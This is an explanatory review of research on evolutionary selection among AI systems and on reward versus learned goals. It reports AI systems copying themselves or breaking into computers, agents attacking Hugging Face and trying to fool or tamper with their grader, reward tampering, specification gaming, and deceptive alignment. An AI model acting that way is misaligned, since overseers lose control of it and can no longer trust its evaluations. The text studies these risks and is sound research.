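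*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that even breeding AI agents could go wrong. Farmers selected for traits that did not help animals escape human control, but developers select for intelligence, which might help AI escape. Any imperfect control over reproduction would also favour agents that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

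The paper was partly a response to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, which compares AI development to domestication. In a letter to PNAS, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denied that it was close. A longer version, Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers the objection that many users and companies now shape AI. It argues that dog breeding was still breeding even though thousands of people did it without central direction. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, has to pass tests that humans chose. Boudry adds that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control, and that apparent deception probably lowers a model's fitness because developers train it away.

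*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think they could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

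In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged only behaviour and appearance. But the number of copies matters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, while a service with ten million uses a day would fail about ten times daily. Boudry has the stronger argument about how today's models reproduce, since people still make nearly all the copies that last, but people may not notice every trait they are selecting.

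Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether its changes persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can access outside itself. They would also require developers to keep lineage records that include reward models. These records could help show whether a reward survived because of its results or only because nobody had changed it.

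### Passing the test while doing harm

Three papers from 2026 model how selection could change populations of AI systems. None reports observations of selection among deployed systems.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) treats each AI model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive.

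Models with better test scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring copy their beliefs, and in some versions mutation replaces a few at random. True value has no direct effect on reproduction. If ρ is the correlation between signal and value, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% when the two are unrelated and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. In the simplest simulation, selection raised the share to about 35% when they were unrelated, because it kept beliefs that looked good and half of those were harmful. The share fell to zero when they were perfectly correlated. The final test scores were nearly the same in both cases, so an evaluator could not have used them to tell the populations apart.

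Another version draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, which Eicher finds troubling. Comparing these two percentages probably exaggerates the increase, because some beliefs from the other clusters also look good and do harm.

Eicher then tried to improve the tests. Making the evaluator steadily better at detecting true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. On its own, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced average true value. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no clear change in scores. Mutation may help by supplying better beliefs for the improved tests to select, but Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear which combination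 matters.

### Altruists that police one another

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether agents can keep one another altruistic. In the model, agents grow barley or hops and must trade to brew beer. Each agent then divides its beer between giving it to humans and expanding its own farm, and agents that invest more in expansion leave more copies. Giving beer to humans therefore always reduces the number of copies an agent leaves and brings it nothing in return.

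Simple altruists lose to selfish mutants. Altruists that refuse to trade with selfish agents do better, but a mutant can drop the refusal without being punished, and selfish agents can then spread. Chassang proves that a stricter rule resists rare mutants. Agents following it share, and they trade only with agents that follow the whole rule.

Even so, the stricter rule does not last in a small population with repeated mutations. Suppose its followers, the enforcers, give half their beer to humans. Each type can trade only with its own kind, so if a share u of the population is selfish, a selfish agent's fitness is u and an enforcer's is (1 − u)/2:

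| Selfish agents | Selfish agent's fitness | Enforcer's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Selfish agents need to reach only a third of the population to take over, while enforcers need two thirds, so chance will lead to selfish takeovers much more often. With ten agents and very rare mutations, Chassang's formula implies that the population consists of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time, and even less in larger populations.

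Chassang's remedy is an agent that behaves selfishly unless its own type is common enough, in which case it shares and refuses trade. If the threshold for sharing is two thirds of the population, and mutations are again assumed to be very rare, the population consists entirely of these agents at least half the time.

Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making the decisions. Each of 100 farms had a constitution, a short list of written principles that its trading partner could read. Forty farms changed hands each round, and the model revised every constitution in the light of recent results. These are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds:

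| Starting constitution | Share of beer going to humans | Total beer for humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that don't enforce | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| The same, but relaxed when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three it averaged about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Selection may not be the only cause. The revisions encouraged agents to record which seeds grew well, and these notes could displace principles about humans even if all farms were copied equally often. Giving new farms to randomly chosen parents would show how much of the decline came from revision alone.

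Chassang considers the closest real case to be the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used a message board to spread techniques, recruit others and pass on a mistaken idea of how the evaluation scored them. The reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. Ideas spread from agent to agent, which is closer to cultural evolution than to the inheritance in the farming game.

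### When helping humans pays

In November, Lo and Zhao asked when selection would favour AI systems that help humans even though helping reduces their own replication. In their model, helpers use a fraction c of their resources to help humans, while other systems use everything to make copies, so helpers leave fewer copies in most generations. But with probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and its members then need to be restored. Humans may prefer to restore the ones that helped.

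Suppose humans restore all the helpers and nobody else, and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share f of its members help, its long-run growth is:

p log(hf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

Here h is the number of copies a restored helper leaves, and m is the number a non-helper leaves in a normal generation. Setting the slope to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. If failures occur in 2% of generations (p = 0.02) and helping uses 5% of resources (c = 0.05), the best share of helpers, f, is 40%. Helping works as insurance, much like the hedging against shared risk in Brennan and colleagues' model.

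Humans will sometimes restore the wrong systems, and the lineage may be able to restore some of its own members. If humans restore a helper with probability s and a non-helper with probability 1 − s, and the lineage's own restoring capacity is a times that of humans, the best share becomes:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

A negative result means no helping at all. With the same risk and cost as before:

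| Human accuracy (s) | Self-restoration (a) | Best share of helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0% |

A lineage that depends on humans therefore becomes helpful only if humans also identify the helpers fairly accurately. If the reward humans give helpers in normal times makes up for what helpers lose by helping, selection favours helping every time.

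Lo and Zhao also show how this arrangement could fail. People who identify helpers bear the whole burden of doing so, while everyone benefits, so selection among humans can remove the habit. Human help is limited, and a growing AI population can leave too little for each system. Overly strong penalties for systems that humans judge unhelpful can favour evasion. Even a lineage that still helps may not help enough for humans to survive.

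As in Brennan and colleagues' model, the insurance works only if some members of a lineage help and others do not. This is a serious limitation, because copies of one network may well act alike in similar situations.

### A reward is not yet a goal

In all three models, offspring directly inherit the traits under selection, which are beliefs, constitutions and rates of helping. In reinforcement learning, a reward has to train a network first, and the network may learn to pursue something else, so selecting a reward does not directly select the agent's goal.

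*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a well-known version of this argument. Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. That inner objective only has to produce good scores during training, so it could lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere. In the most worrying case, called deceptive alignment, the network behaves well in training so that training will not change its objective.

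Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will probably not pursue reward for its own sake. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, and that processing was about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing it would train the robot to care about the button, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

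Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. Selection also favours agents that pursue anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red things will score as well as one that seeks the goal.

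A reward can be an adaptation even if the agent learns a goal that differs from it, because selection acts on the behaviour that the reward produces. But the learned goal can't be read from the reward alone. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, a prey animal with a reward weight against predators might have learned to avoid one particular shape. A different network, or the same network in a new environment, could learn a different goal from the same reward.

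Whether Turner's argument applies depends on the algorithm. A 2023 note limits it to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The planners in Sorg's experiments are a clear example, since they choose the plan with the highest predicted reward.

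Turner returned to the question in a later post on the website TurnTrout, after language models had become known for "reward hacking". Turner argues that most of this is specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. This exploits a badly specified task but does not show that the model values reward itself. An Anthropic experiment was designed to lead a model towards reward tampering, but the model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

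Turner nevertheless considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. The original essay assumed that agents would learn other goals before they had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

The Hugging Face attack makes this concession look important. According to Lo and Zhao, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The grade was an evaluation score, not a training reward, so the agents may have learned to seek good grades because grades and rewards had gone together in training, or they may have wanted the grade for some further purpose. Turner proposes making agents choose between getting more reward without finishing the task and finishing it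 without more reward, to see whether they reliably take the reward in many different settings.
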